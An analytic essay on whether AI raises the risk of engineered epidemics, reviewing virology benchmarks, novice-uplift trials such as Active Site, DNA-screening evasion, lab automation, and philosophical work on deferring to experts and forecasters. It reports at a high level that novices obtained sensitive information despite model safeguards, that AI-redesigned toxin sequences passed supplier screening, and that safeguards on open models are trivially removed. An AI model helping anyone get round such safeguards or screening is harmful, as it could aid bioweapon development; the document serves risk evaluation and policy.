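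The strict marking makes the difference between people and models look larger than it would on an ordinary test. If a question has five statements and a test-taker judges each correctly 74% of the time, the chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. At 85% per statement, it is 44%. So o3 may have judged about 85% of individual statements correctly, compared with about 74% for the virologists. That is still a clear lead, and over a long experiment with many decisions it could matter as much as the headline scores suggest.

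Virologists who average 22% on the test still run working laboratories, so a high score alone can't be what makes experiments succeed. In the lab, they normally have colleagues, time, and the failed experiment in front of them.

Jasper Götting, who led the test's development, told Transformer that o3's result at first shocked his team. He came to think that people call this knowledge "tacit" because they can't hold so many scattered facts in their heads without years of experience to connect them, whereas a model can. Critics of de-skilling reply that this narrows the term to tips that can be put into words. Jia and colleagues, borrowing from earlier researchers, distinguish "weak" tacit knowledge, which is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't, from "somatic" tacit knowledge, which is muscle memory and other bodily skill. The Virology Capabilities Test is good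 evidence that models have a lot of the weak kind, but no written test could show that a model can pass on the somatic kind.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology test items are no longer informative about the newest models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult items that theory links to real-world risk. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that use raw data from routine experiments, because the tidy charts and images in published papers leave out much of the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

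### Novices at a computer

The scores describe models on their own, but an attacker would have to get the answers out of them and recognise the good ones. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested how well beginners do this. The team, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, recruited 57 people. Ten, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, took written tests over two months, alternating between working with AI models and with only the internet. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. Most did one longer computer task each, with or without AI.

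Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The AI-assisted novices also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed, despite the models' safeguards.

Some of these results are less dramatic than they sound. A fourfold improvement can mean going from 7% to 28%, which still leaves most answers wrong, and 28% is what the novices with AI scored on the Virology Capabilities Test. The experts they beat had at most half an hour per question, while the novices had ample time. Only ten people took the written tests, so a few unusually able or diligent ones could affect the results.

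Models working alone often did better than novices working with models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 had scored 43.8%. The novices could consult o3 and several other models, but their answers left out much of the models' knowledge. The test only requires choosing the right statements on a screen, and novices would probably lose more of that knowledge when working with their hands.

### Novices in a laboratory

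The best evidence on this question comes from the Active Site trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, none with more than two weeks of experience in the main techniques, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 156 hours over eight weeks. They had no instructions and could read online forums but not ask anyone for help. Scientists who did not know which participants had used AI judged the results.

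The three core tasks model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence and use a virus that cannot replicate by itself. Active Site reports that four of 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%).

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
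| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The trial was too small to show that AI doesn't help beginners in the laboratory, though people often cite it as proof. The team had planned for 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and outside forecasters also expected more successes. There were only nine in all, and two more in the AI group would have put it ahead.

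If AI doubled a novice's odds of finishing, the rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12%. On average, five people would then finish in the group without AI and nine or ten in the group with it, and groups of this size often differ that much by chance. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect, was about 36% for a doubling of the odds and 73% for a tripling. Even if AI had doubled the odds, the most likely result was still no significant difference. By a standard approximation, a 90% chance of detecting a doubling would take more than 400 people in each group.

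The team combined all five tasks in one statistical model after seeing how few people had finished. The model estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could have made novices somewhat less successful or more than doubled their success, but the model gives an 85.5% probability that it helped at least a little. The upper end of the interval is the most useful part of the result because it makes a fivefold effect on ordinary tasks very unlikely for beginners using the models of mid-2025.

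More detailed measures also favoured AI. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. The rest may not have gained much by doing so, because neither heavier use of AI nor uploading more pictures was associated with greater success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

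The pattern of failures fits poorly with the view that hands-on skill is the main obstacle. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, the sort of skills people are supposed to need a mentor to learn. More than half of the novices without AI managed it. Far fewer assembled the DNA, a task that begins with choosing the right pieces on a computer.

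In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined that task using the AI group's notebooks and chat transcripts. They found that only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) produced the right result. The original analysis credited 56 people with ordering the correct DNA, which made the success rate 21%, and poor bench work seemed to have stopped the other 44. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. The models had often given bad advice at this point. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly phrased questions.

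The 41% is an upper estimate, since people who chose the wrong DNA may also have been worse at the bench. If we generously assume that all 60 people who ordered any materials had received correct advice and that 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people with AI (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. Most would still have failed at this one task. The trial probably underestimates how much current models would help beginners, but nobody will know by how much until someone repeats it.

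In some ways the trial was also easier than a real attack. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, they did not have to hide, and they practised the tasks separately without combining them into one project. Olvera adds that the virus was simpler to make than influenza and that the trial did not cover release. But real attackers could ask people for help under some pretext and take longer than eight weeks, and they would presumably care more about succeeding than students on an hourly wage.

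### People who already have some training

Most of the biosecurity experts that Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled attackers than about novices. AI may also help skilled attackers most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review of the evidence, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Richard Moulange likewise expects the largest boost for people with intermediate skills. If so, trials with beginners would reveal the danger late, because a model that can guide a beginner through the work will already have been helping graduate students for some time.

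The published evidence fits this view, but it is weak and almost all of it comes from written plans. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, the biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant. The effect was clearer in Anthropic's 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview, where biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 without it, although none of their plans was fully workable. Both companies were testing their own products, so they had reasons to report low numbers (to release the model) as well as high ones (to advertise it).

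The Active Site trial offers a little evidence on the other side. About half of its participants were studying biological subjects, and Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI helped more when people had more biology experience. However, they could check this only for growing cells, and all the participants were beginners at laboratory work. No published trial seems to have tested trained biologists in a laboratory. Such a trial would be hard to run because experts differ so much. One solution is to have each person do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare that person's two results.

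One argument for continuing to worry about novices is that there are so many of them. If one person in a million would kill millions of people given the means, the United States has about 300 such people, but the expected number among its roughly 200,000 biology doctorate holders is only 0.2. A typical doctorate holder with that wish would need to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to be equally dangerous. The ratio is much smaller if one counts everyone with some training. Jia and colleagues cite 131,500 American degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022 alone, so a few million Americans probably have one, and at the same rate a few of them would be dangerous. The argument also assumes that skill and motive are unrelated, but people with graduate degrees ran Aum's biological programme, and a cult or a state can recruit people with the skills its leaders lack.

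### Materials and machines

Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, thinks AI already lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in ways that once took experts. But he doesn't think it can invent a new virus from scratch, or that anyone, however skilled, can manufacture one without access to key parts of the biological supply chain.

Companies that sell synthetic DNA are an important barrier because they can screen orders, but AI can help people evade that screening. Moulange told 80,000 Hours about an experiment in which AI-redesigned versions of a dangerous toxin got past suppliers' screening, though for ethical reasons the researchers could not test whether the toxin would have worked. Transformer reported in February 2026 that in Anthropic's tests of its Opus 4.6 model, models could design DNA that worked or DNA that evaded screening, but could not reliably do both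 at once. At that time, American law did not require suppliers to screen orders. Governments could therefore strengthen this barrier whether or not AI reduces the need for laboratory skill.

Automation might eventually mean that hands-on skill no longer limits the danger. Olvera reports that even the most sceptical experts she interviewed expect general-purpose laboratory robots to make expertise transferable one day. In 2026 scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described AutoDNA, a laboratory where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that such laboratories reduce the practical skill their users need. But people built and stocked AutoDNA and dealt with several breakdowns, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no living cells, so they are no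 evidence that a novice could do dangerous work there.

Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, has made statements that support both sides of the dispute. In August 2026 RAND (2026) quoted her as warning that AI is lowering the technical, operational and motivational barriers to an attack. Two months later, in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she called getting information out of a model one small step on a long pathway. The statements are compatible, because a barrier can be much lower than before and still stop most people. Her team also found that removing the safeguards from openly downloadable models was trivial and cheap, so the Active Site trial's use of unfiltered models was not unrealistic.

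Evidence on this question goes out of date quickly. Four new leading models came out during the Active Site trial. Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity*, a December 2026 blog post, argues that societies should plan for what AI will be able to do by the time their defences are ready, because specialists keep underestimating it. It cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who in October 2026 did not expect AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis until about 2050, but AI proved it weeks later. A proof requires no laboratory work, so the example is better evidence of how fast AI's advice will improve than of how fast beginners will learn to carry it out.

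In a post for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, proposes running similar trials about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million, less than his figure for one well-known set of written biology questions. It also established how often novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about. He gives the example of newer models raising completion of the core tasks by 15 percentage points, an effect that a repeat trial of the same size would detect roughly 85% of the time.

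## When a non-specialist should defer to specialists

A non-specialist can follow Olvera's argument about laboratory skill, and that of Jia and colleagues, and still be unable to tell who is right. Plato raised this problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Philosophers' recent work on the problem is most useful for cases where "trust the experts" stops being clear advice.

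### Good reasons at second hand

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that a belief can be rational even when the believer has none of the evidence for it. If a cancer researcher tells a layperson that a certain drug does not work, and the layperson has good reason to think that the researcher has done the necessary inquiry, it is rational for the layperson to accept the claim, even if they could not carry out the studies, judge them or perhaps even understand them. The layperson's reasons are about the researcher and add nothing to the case against the drug.

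Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues got a particular number in it. A virologist also lacks expert knowledge of much of the chemistry, statistics and equipment behind her own results.

Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson may raise an objection, but only an expert can judge whether it is a good one, so the layperson may have to accept that it fails while still finding it convincing. He makes exceptions for experts who have a stake in the outcome, are lying, or are bowing to pressure from colleagues. These suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument itself.

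He also concedes that his advice does not work in two situations. A layperson who cannot find out who the experts are has nobody to defer to, and one who finds the best experts divided must suspend judgement or choose on some non-rational basis. AI-related biological risk involves both problems. Virologists presumably agree on many narrow laboratory questions, and Hardwig's argument applies to those. But people with laboratory careers disagree about how much skill an attacker needs, and it is unclear who counts as an expert on the overall risk. Suspending judgement does little to help a government that must decide whether to make DNA suppliers screen their orders, because doing nothing is also a decision. A rough probability would be more useful, but Hardwig's choice between believing and suspending belief does not allow for one.

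### Choosing between rival experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up the harder case, in which two supposed experts contradict each other and a novice knows too little to check either directly. He suggests looking at the two experts' arguments, interests and biases, and track records, as well as how many other experts agree with each and how other experts rate them.

Most premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't check them. But a novice can still notice whether experts answer each other's objections. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. For instance, an outsider can check whether people who cite the Active Site trial as proof that AI doesn't help beginners ever answer the objection that the trial was too small. Goldman warns against judging experts by their speed and polish,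 since coaching can produce both, which is a reason to prefer written exchanges to podcasts.

Counting how many experts agree would require a large survey of virologists, and nobody has done one. Goldman thinks such a count would matter only if the experts had reached their views at least partly independently. A small group of reliable experts who form their own views may deserve more weight than a large group who adopt the views of others.

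Credentials are one kind of rating by other experts. A doctorate in virology shows that established virologists judged the holder competent in their methods, but no comparable qualification exists for estimating the chance of a human-caused epidemic. Goldman also treats credentials as a kind of agreement among experts, because examiners pass people who accept the field's basic methods and facts. Credentials therefore don't help an outsider who suspects that a whole field is wrong about something.

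Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs to show that interests matter. Of the studies with non-profit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Virologists may fear new restrictions on their research, and AI safety researchers may depend on donors who worry about AI, so both groups may be biased. A bias that everyone in a field shares is harder to detect, because an outsider won't find it by asking other members.

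Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. A novice who can't judge an expert's present claims can still judge some past ones, he argues, because a claim can be esoteric when the expert makes it and easy to check later. Few people today could work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Predictions about laboratory trial results and the dates of AI milestones can be checked in the same way, but large human-caused epidemics are too rare for anyone to have a track record of predicting them.

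Goldman is neither hopeful nor despairing about the novice's prospects. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and doubts that novices who try to settle such disputes reliably end up with better-justified judgements. This seems too pessimistic for the virology case, as long as the novice asks a narrower question than who is right about AI and epidemics. For example, a statistician who knows nothing about viruses can tell whether a trial was large enough to detect a doubling.

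### When it takes an expert to recognise one

Goldman's methods work only if outsiders can see something of how well the experts perform. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, looks at fields where they can't. Anyone can see whether a mechanic has fixed a car or whether aeroplanes stay in the air, but most people can't tell a good proof in number theory from nonsense. Outsiders can still have reason to trust a "subtle" field like this if another field, whose results they can judge, relies on it. They can trust particle physicists, for example, because nuclear engineers rely on them and nuclear reactors work. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such link a cognitive island, and his likeliest examples are morality and aesthetics. He also describes "cognitive swamps", where outsiders could in principle test the experts but find the tests very hard to read. High finance before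 the mortgage crash may have been one.

Outsiders can judge virology by its results, because vaccines and diagnostic tests depend on it and they can see that these work. Estimates of the chance of a human-caused epidemic are harder to check, because the event is rare and success in neighbouring fields is weak evidence of skill at making such estimates. Developing a good vaccine is evidence that someone understands a virus, but not that they know how many people would like to release one. Developing a good language model is even weaker evidence that someone understands epidemics.

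Nguyen's main worry is what he calls a runaway echo chamber. On an island, people have to use their own judgement of the subject to choose advisers, so those who start out mistaken tend to choose mistaken advisers, who strengthen the mistake. This can happen to careful, honest people. A reader who already fears engineered viruses may find Kevin Esvelt thoughtful and Claus Wilke complacent, while a sceptical reader may have the opposite reaction, and both may become more confident. One protection is to set the criteria for choosing experts before finding out what they think, as in the Forum post's proposal to survey specialists regardless of how worried they are.

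### A question that makes everyone a trespasser

Even someone who is clearly an expert may be answering a question that is only partly about her own field. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence, and enough skill in interpreting it, to answer the field's questions reliably or responsibly. A trespasser is an expert in one field who passes judgement on questions in another. Ballantyne's best-known example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel prizes who wrongly promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease.

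Ballantyne thinks trespassing is common because so many questions are "hybridized", meaning that a good answer requires evidence or skills from more than one field. How much AI will raise the chance of a human-caused epidemic is a hybridized question because it depends on what models can do, what happens in laboratories, and who wants to cause mass death. Very few people could answer it without trespassing. A virologist who answers "hardly at all" is trespassing on computer science and security studies, just as an AI safety researcher who answers "a great deal" is trespassing on virology.

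Ballantyne has no objection to investigating other people's fields. His complaint is about confident conclusions, and he thinks trespassers should become less confident unless they have a good defence. He considers three and finds that each rarely succeeds:

- **The other field has nothing relevant to offer.** A virologist could hardly maintain this about AI research after models had outscored virologists on troubleshooting questions, and an AI researcher could hardly maintain it about laboratory work after so few of Active Site's novices had finished.
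- **The trespasser's own evidence settles the question.** If it did, the trespasser would have to explain why well-informed people are still arguing.
- **The trespasser's skills carry over.** Psychologists have found that skills often carry over to similar tasks but much less reliably to dissimilar ones.

He illustrates the third defence with an experiment from 1941, in which schoolboys shot at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth, which was a small change to a familiar task. In another study, researchers told children that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number, because they treated the question like the arithmetic problems around it. An AI researcher used to software could make a similar mistake by assuming that a working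 virus is as easy to copy as a working program.

Ballantyne calls it trespassing when experts judge questions outside their own field. In his terms, the asymmetry claim is that people who work on AI trespass on virology more successfully than virologists trespass on AI. He would want a record of good judgement in the other field, since success in one's own field is only weak evidence of it. The few forecasts that anyone has scored are a start on such a record.

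A more modest option is to make conditional claims. A virologist who says "if a model could reliably diagnose failed experiments, beginners would get this much further" makes no claim about whether models can do it, and Ballantyne counts such statements as part of the speaker's own field. This supports the other commenter's suggestion that a policy analyst write out the scenarios and virologists judge the separate steps. Somebody still has to put the steps together, though, and that person will be trespassing too. Ballantyne's remedy is to trespass only in collaboration with people from the other fields. He admits that a trespasser may be unable to tell whether a collaborator's views are typical of the field.

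Critics have objected to the metaphor of trespassing. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to decide who is a trespasser, and notes that it is far from clear that a biologist who writes about religion has left his own field. The boundaries are also disputed here, because whether safety researchers or virologists are intruding depends on whether AI-assisted misuse belongs to the study of dangerous AI abilities or to virology. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassing is justified more often than philosophers have thought, provided that the trespasser has relevant skills and evidence and a refined sense of how and to whom to defer. This seems a fair standard for safety researchers who write about viruses. They should know which of their claims virologists dispute and give those disputes real weight, but they don't need a doctorate in virology.

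### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about how an outsider should treat the opinion of someone whose judgement is clearly better. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that the authority's belief should replace the outsider's own reasons for and against. Jennifer Lackey holds that an expert is more like an adviser, whose opinion is evidence to weigh along with everything else.

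The case for replacing one's own judgement with a specialist's is that the specialist is more accurate. Suppose a virologist correctly answers 90% of yes-or-no questions about whether experiments will work, an outsider correctly answers 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the virologist will be right on 27 of those (79%). An outsider who sometimes goes with his own answer will therefore be less accurate than one who always defers, unless he can tell which of those questions the virologist got wrong.

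The same figures also support Lackey's side. The outsider and the virologist are right 95% of the time when they agree, but the virologist is right only 79% of the time when they disagree. An outsider who ignored his own reasons would be 90% confident in the virologist's answer in both cases. He would give the same yes-or-no answers as someone who weighed the evidence, but his probabilities would be less accurate, and decisions about rare disasters depend on those probabilities.

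An outsider should give weight to his own doubts only if he has reasons that the virologist has not already taken into account. If his doubts come from a magazine article whose arguments she knows and has rejected, weighing them again counts them twice, and he should adopt her view. Outsiders almost never have anything to add about whether an experiment would work, but one who uses current AI models every day may well know something about what they can do that the virologist doesn't.

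Lackey also objects that people who have set aside all their own reasons can't notice when an authority says something monstrous or absurd. Zagzebski's defenders can reply that such a statement would show that the person isn't an authority. But a layperson needs some of those discarded reasons to recognize the statement as monstrous or absurd. For example, if a virologist told a newspaper that no AI model could help anyone troubleshoot an experiment, readers who knew the results of the Virology Capabilities Test should doubt the claim, but they would have to rely on that knowledge to do so.

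*Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) gives a historical reason for caution about strict deference. Members of ACT UP, an AIDS activist group, successfully challenged credentialed experts in a highly technical field. Such challenges probably take a lot of organisation and hard work and succeed only on narrow matters, so the example doesn't justify casual dissent. But the activists would never have done that work if they had let the experts' view replace their own from the start.

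### The rule as a formula

Philosophers who work with probabilities have a precise definition of treating someone as an expert. Let H be the claim that a human-caused epidemic will kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. You treat a virologist as an expert on H if, for every number x,

P(H | her probability for H is x) = x.

The left side is the probability you would give H on learning that hers is x. If she says 0.3%, you say 0.3%.

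In *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, Hall distinguishes two reasons to trust an expert. A "database expert" has more information than you do, while an "analyst expert" is better at working out what a given body of information implies. Adopting a database expert's probability as your own works only if she knows everything relevant that you know. If a forecaster announced a 20% chance of rain this morning and you can now see black clouds overhead, you shouldn't stick to 20%, however good she is.

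You can still defer to her about what black clouds mean. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls this treating someone as a guru. If X is your extra information and P′ stands for the adviser's probabilities, the modified rule is

P(H | the adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X).

Your probability for H should be the one the specialist would give if she assumed X were true. Someone who knows that a model has matched the top virology team should therefore start from the biology experts' conditional estimate of 1.5% a year rather than their unconditional estimate of 0.3%. The doubts about how respondents understood the condition still apply.

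Hall's distinction is also a partial answer to the asymmetry claim. A virologist who knows little about the latest models is a poor database expert on AI, but she may still be the best available analyst of what a given AI ability would mean in a laboratory. Her lack of knowledge about AI is a reason to give her the missing facts before asking for her opinion. It would justify disregarding her only if she couldn't use those facts.

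The simple formula also has trouble with experts who doubt themselves, according to *Deference Done Better* (2021). If the formula applies to every claim, it applies to the claim E that P′ are the probabilities that deserve deference. Once you assume E, your probability for E is 1, so the formula requires P′ to give E a probability of 1 as well, which means the expert must be certain of her own expertise. A sensible virologist has some doubt about hers, and that should hardly disqualify her as someone to defer to.

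The paper's remedy is to define deference in terms of decisions. You defer to someone if you would rather make any decision using her opinions than your own. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) gives a corresponding condition for estimates. If you learn only that the expert's estimate is above some threshold, your own should be above it too. People usually trust an expert on some subjects and not others, and thinking about decisions makes those limits easier to find. For example, a legislator might let virologists' probabilities determine the rules on laboratory accidents but not the rules on releasing AI models.

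### Why nobody can fully defer to two people

*No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* shows that it is inconsistent for an outsider to treat both a virologist and an AI safety researcher as experts on H and also to take some average of their probabilities when they disagree.

Suppose an outsider would adopt a virologist's probability, A, after hearing only A, and a safety researcher's probability, B, after hearing only B, but would settle on the midpoint after hearing both. Once the outsider has heard A, the midpoint will average out at A only if they expect B to equal A on average. By the same reasoning, an outsider who has heard only B must expect A to equal B on average. Both conditions can hold only if the outsider is sure in advance that the two experts will always agree. Other weights lead to the same result, as long as both experts get some weight.

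An outsider who plans to average two experts' estimates can't consistently adopt either one in full after hearing it alone. If the virologist says 0.1% and the outsider expects safety researchers to give a higher number, the outsider's own estimate should already be a little above 0.1%.

### Modesty and its critics

People close to AI safety debated the same problems in 2017. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has also worked on biosecurity, argued in "In defence of epistemic modesty" that people should give their own opinions no extra weight for being their own. He reasoned that if two equally able and well-informed people disagree, each has the same grounds for thinking the other mistaken, and an impartial observer would favour neither. Experts have probably already considered an amateur's arguments, so an amateur who adjusts the expert view to reflect those arguments counts them twice.

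Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, criticized this kind of modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, arguing that whole professions can fail in predictable ways when nobody in them gains by doing better. In one example, he sided with economists who thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, although the bank's officials had far more expertise than he did. In another, he treated his partner's winter depression with much more light than standard lamps give, after finding no study that had tried it. He thought outsiders should ask, case by case, whether someone who knew better would have been able to act on it and been rewarded, since he didn't believe they could beat experts everywhere. He also thought it much easier to pick the right side in a dispute between experts than to outdo all of them.

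By Yudkowsky's test, outsiders have some licence not to defer here. A virologist's career depends on good experiments, and hardly at all on accurately estimating how AI changes the risk of an attack, so there is no strong reason to expect such estimates to be good. But the same is true of many people in AI safety, who will rarely face consequences for a wrong estimate of an event that may never happen. Lewis complained that people who explain away experts' views seldom apply the explanation to themselves, and they should do so here.

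Modesty is difficult to apply because somebody has to choose the experts. A modest person who follows biologists may end up far from one who follows AI-risk specialists, although both are deferring conscientiously. Elga (2010) also points out a logical problem in *How to disagree about how to disagree*. A policy of always yielding to disagreement gives incoherent advice when people disagree about the policy itself. If enough people whom Lewis respects reject modesty, he would have to move towards their view to follow his own policy. Elga proposes yielding on many matters but not on how to handle disagreement.

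Yudkowsky's test and Lewis's modesty differ most when an outsider has a reason to think a profession's judgement is poor. Both support deferring to a virologist on whether a particular experiment would work, because her livelihood depends on getting it right and she finds out quickly when she is wrong.

### What agreement is worth among people who learned from each other

Modesty also requires counting opinions, and the count can be badly wrong if people got their opinions from each other. Let H now be the claim that AI will at least double the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic by 2030, and suppose an outsider initially gives H a 20% probability. Suppose also that a well-read safety researcher would believe H 80% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. Learning that one such researcher believes H doubles the outsider's odds from 1:4 to 2:4, which raises the probability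 to 33%.

If five researchers reached the same belief separately, each would double the odds, taking them from 1:4 to 32:4 and raising the outsider's probability to 89%. But if the other four adopted the first one's opinion, they would have agreed with it whether H was true or false, so their agreement is no evidence and the outsider should stay at 33%.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose each of the four copies the first researcher three quarters of the time and otherwise thinks independently. Each then has a 95% chance of agreeing if H is true (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) and an 85% chance if it is false (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4). Each agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.12, and all four together raise the outsider's probability for H from 33% to 44%.

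Dissent is far more informative than agreement. Each of these four disagrees with the first researcher 5% of the time if H is true and 15% of the time if it is false, so a single dissent cuts the odds of H to a third of what they were. Dissent from someone who never copies would have exactly the same effect, because a copier who dissents must have been thinking independently on that occasion. In a close-knit community, an outsider can learn more from one member who disagrees than from several who agree.

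Goldman proves that a follower's agreement with a leader adds evidence only if the follower would have been less likely to agree had the leader been wrong, however often the two agree. A follower who thinks of new objections to the leader's reasons and finds that the objections fail has added evidence, even though the opinion started with the leader.

Other philosophers have resisted the argument. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, people should presume that experts' opinions are independent. Goldman replied that this presumption is unsafe because people in the same field very often share influences. Nguyen notes that David Coady and Lackey have also challenged Goldman's case against counting heads. Followers may have chosen their leader well. If four virologists with different training all decide to trust the same colleague's view of AI, their choice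 is some evidence that she is reliable, though weaker than four separate investigations would be.

These dependencies affect both sides of the dispute. If five people put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and all five got the figure from Toby Ord, they are repeating one estimate. The biorisk experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament came partly through the Effective Altruism Forum and groups working on existential risk, so many had probably read the same arguments. Virologists share textbooks and teachers, and their views on AI may come from the same few news stories.

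People can limit the damage by reporting their independent impressions separately from their final beliefs. An independent impression is what a person would believe from the arguments alone, before adjusting for what others think. Lewis drew the same distinction between how things look by one's own lights and what one believes all things considered, and many people in the effective altruism community now state both. A safety researcher might say, "The arguments alone would put me at 2% a year, but most biologists I respect are much lower, so I act on 0.5%."

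The 0.5% is the better number for someone who wants this one person's best advice. But someone combining the opinions of ten researchers should ask for their independent impressions, because otherwise the biologists' views would be counted ten times, once through each researcher's adjustment. Even these impressions are not fully independent, since people mostly think about the arguments that their friends and colleagues discuss.

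Members of Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel could revise their answers after seeing the group's results. The revised answers may well be more accurate than the first ones, because members could learn from each other's reasons. But the first answers are a better guide to how many members had separately concluded that AI-assisted weapons are a grave danger.

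## How well each group's forecasts have held up

Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence a novice could get about an expert, and a few partial records now exist for AI and biology. Forecasters predicted the Active Site results before seeing them, the earliest forecasts from the 2022 tournament can now be checked, and COVID-19 tested both disease experts and the amateurs who second-guessed them. Each record is relevant to part of the asymmetry claim, though none was designed to test it.

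### Predicting how novices would do

Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, and the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts what share of the novices in each trial group would complete all three core tasks. The trial's team had already assumed success rates to calculate how many people to recruit.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
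|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who presumably know the work best, were furthest from the result, and chance in the trial can't account for their error. With about 76 people in each arm of the trial, the results are compatible with true success rates of roughly 3% to 14% without AI and 2% to 13% with it. The superforecasters' 8% is well within these ranges and their 16% is slightly above them, while both of the virologists' figures are far too high.

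It is less certain that virologists in general would do worse than superforecasters, because 17 is a small sample. When the institute compared the virologists with everyone else, the p-value was 0.065 for the AI group's success rate and 0.179 for the internet-only group's. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not differ, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The evidence of a difference between superforecasters and the two expert groups combined was weaker, with p-values of 0.239 and 0.727. These tests compare means, which a few extreme guesses can distort, so they may understate a real difference between typical members.

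The institute also ran a bootstrap check, repeatedly drawing new samples at random from the same respondents to see how often a pattern recurs. Superforecasters had the lowest medians, biosecurity experts the next lowest and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the draws. Three groups can come in six orders, so any given order would appear about 17% of the time by chance. The institute calls the ordering robust, which somewhat overstates the result, because the ordering may have failed to appear in almost a quarter of the draws.

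The institute's footnotes contain better evidence. The institute scored everyone on twelve questions about the trial and picked out the most accurate fifth, 15 people. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts, and none were virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to profession, about three of the 15 should have been virologists, and the chance of getting none would be about 1.5%. The institute chose the cut-off after trying several, which weakens the result somewhat. And because all twelve questions concern one trial, a single mistaken belief about how capable beginners are could have made most of a virologist's answers inaccurate.

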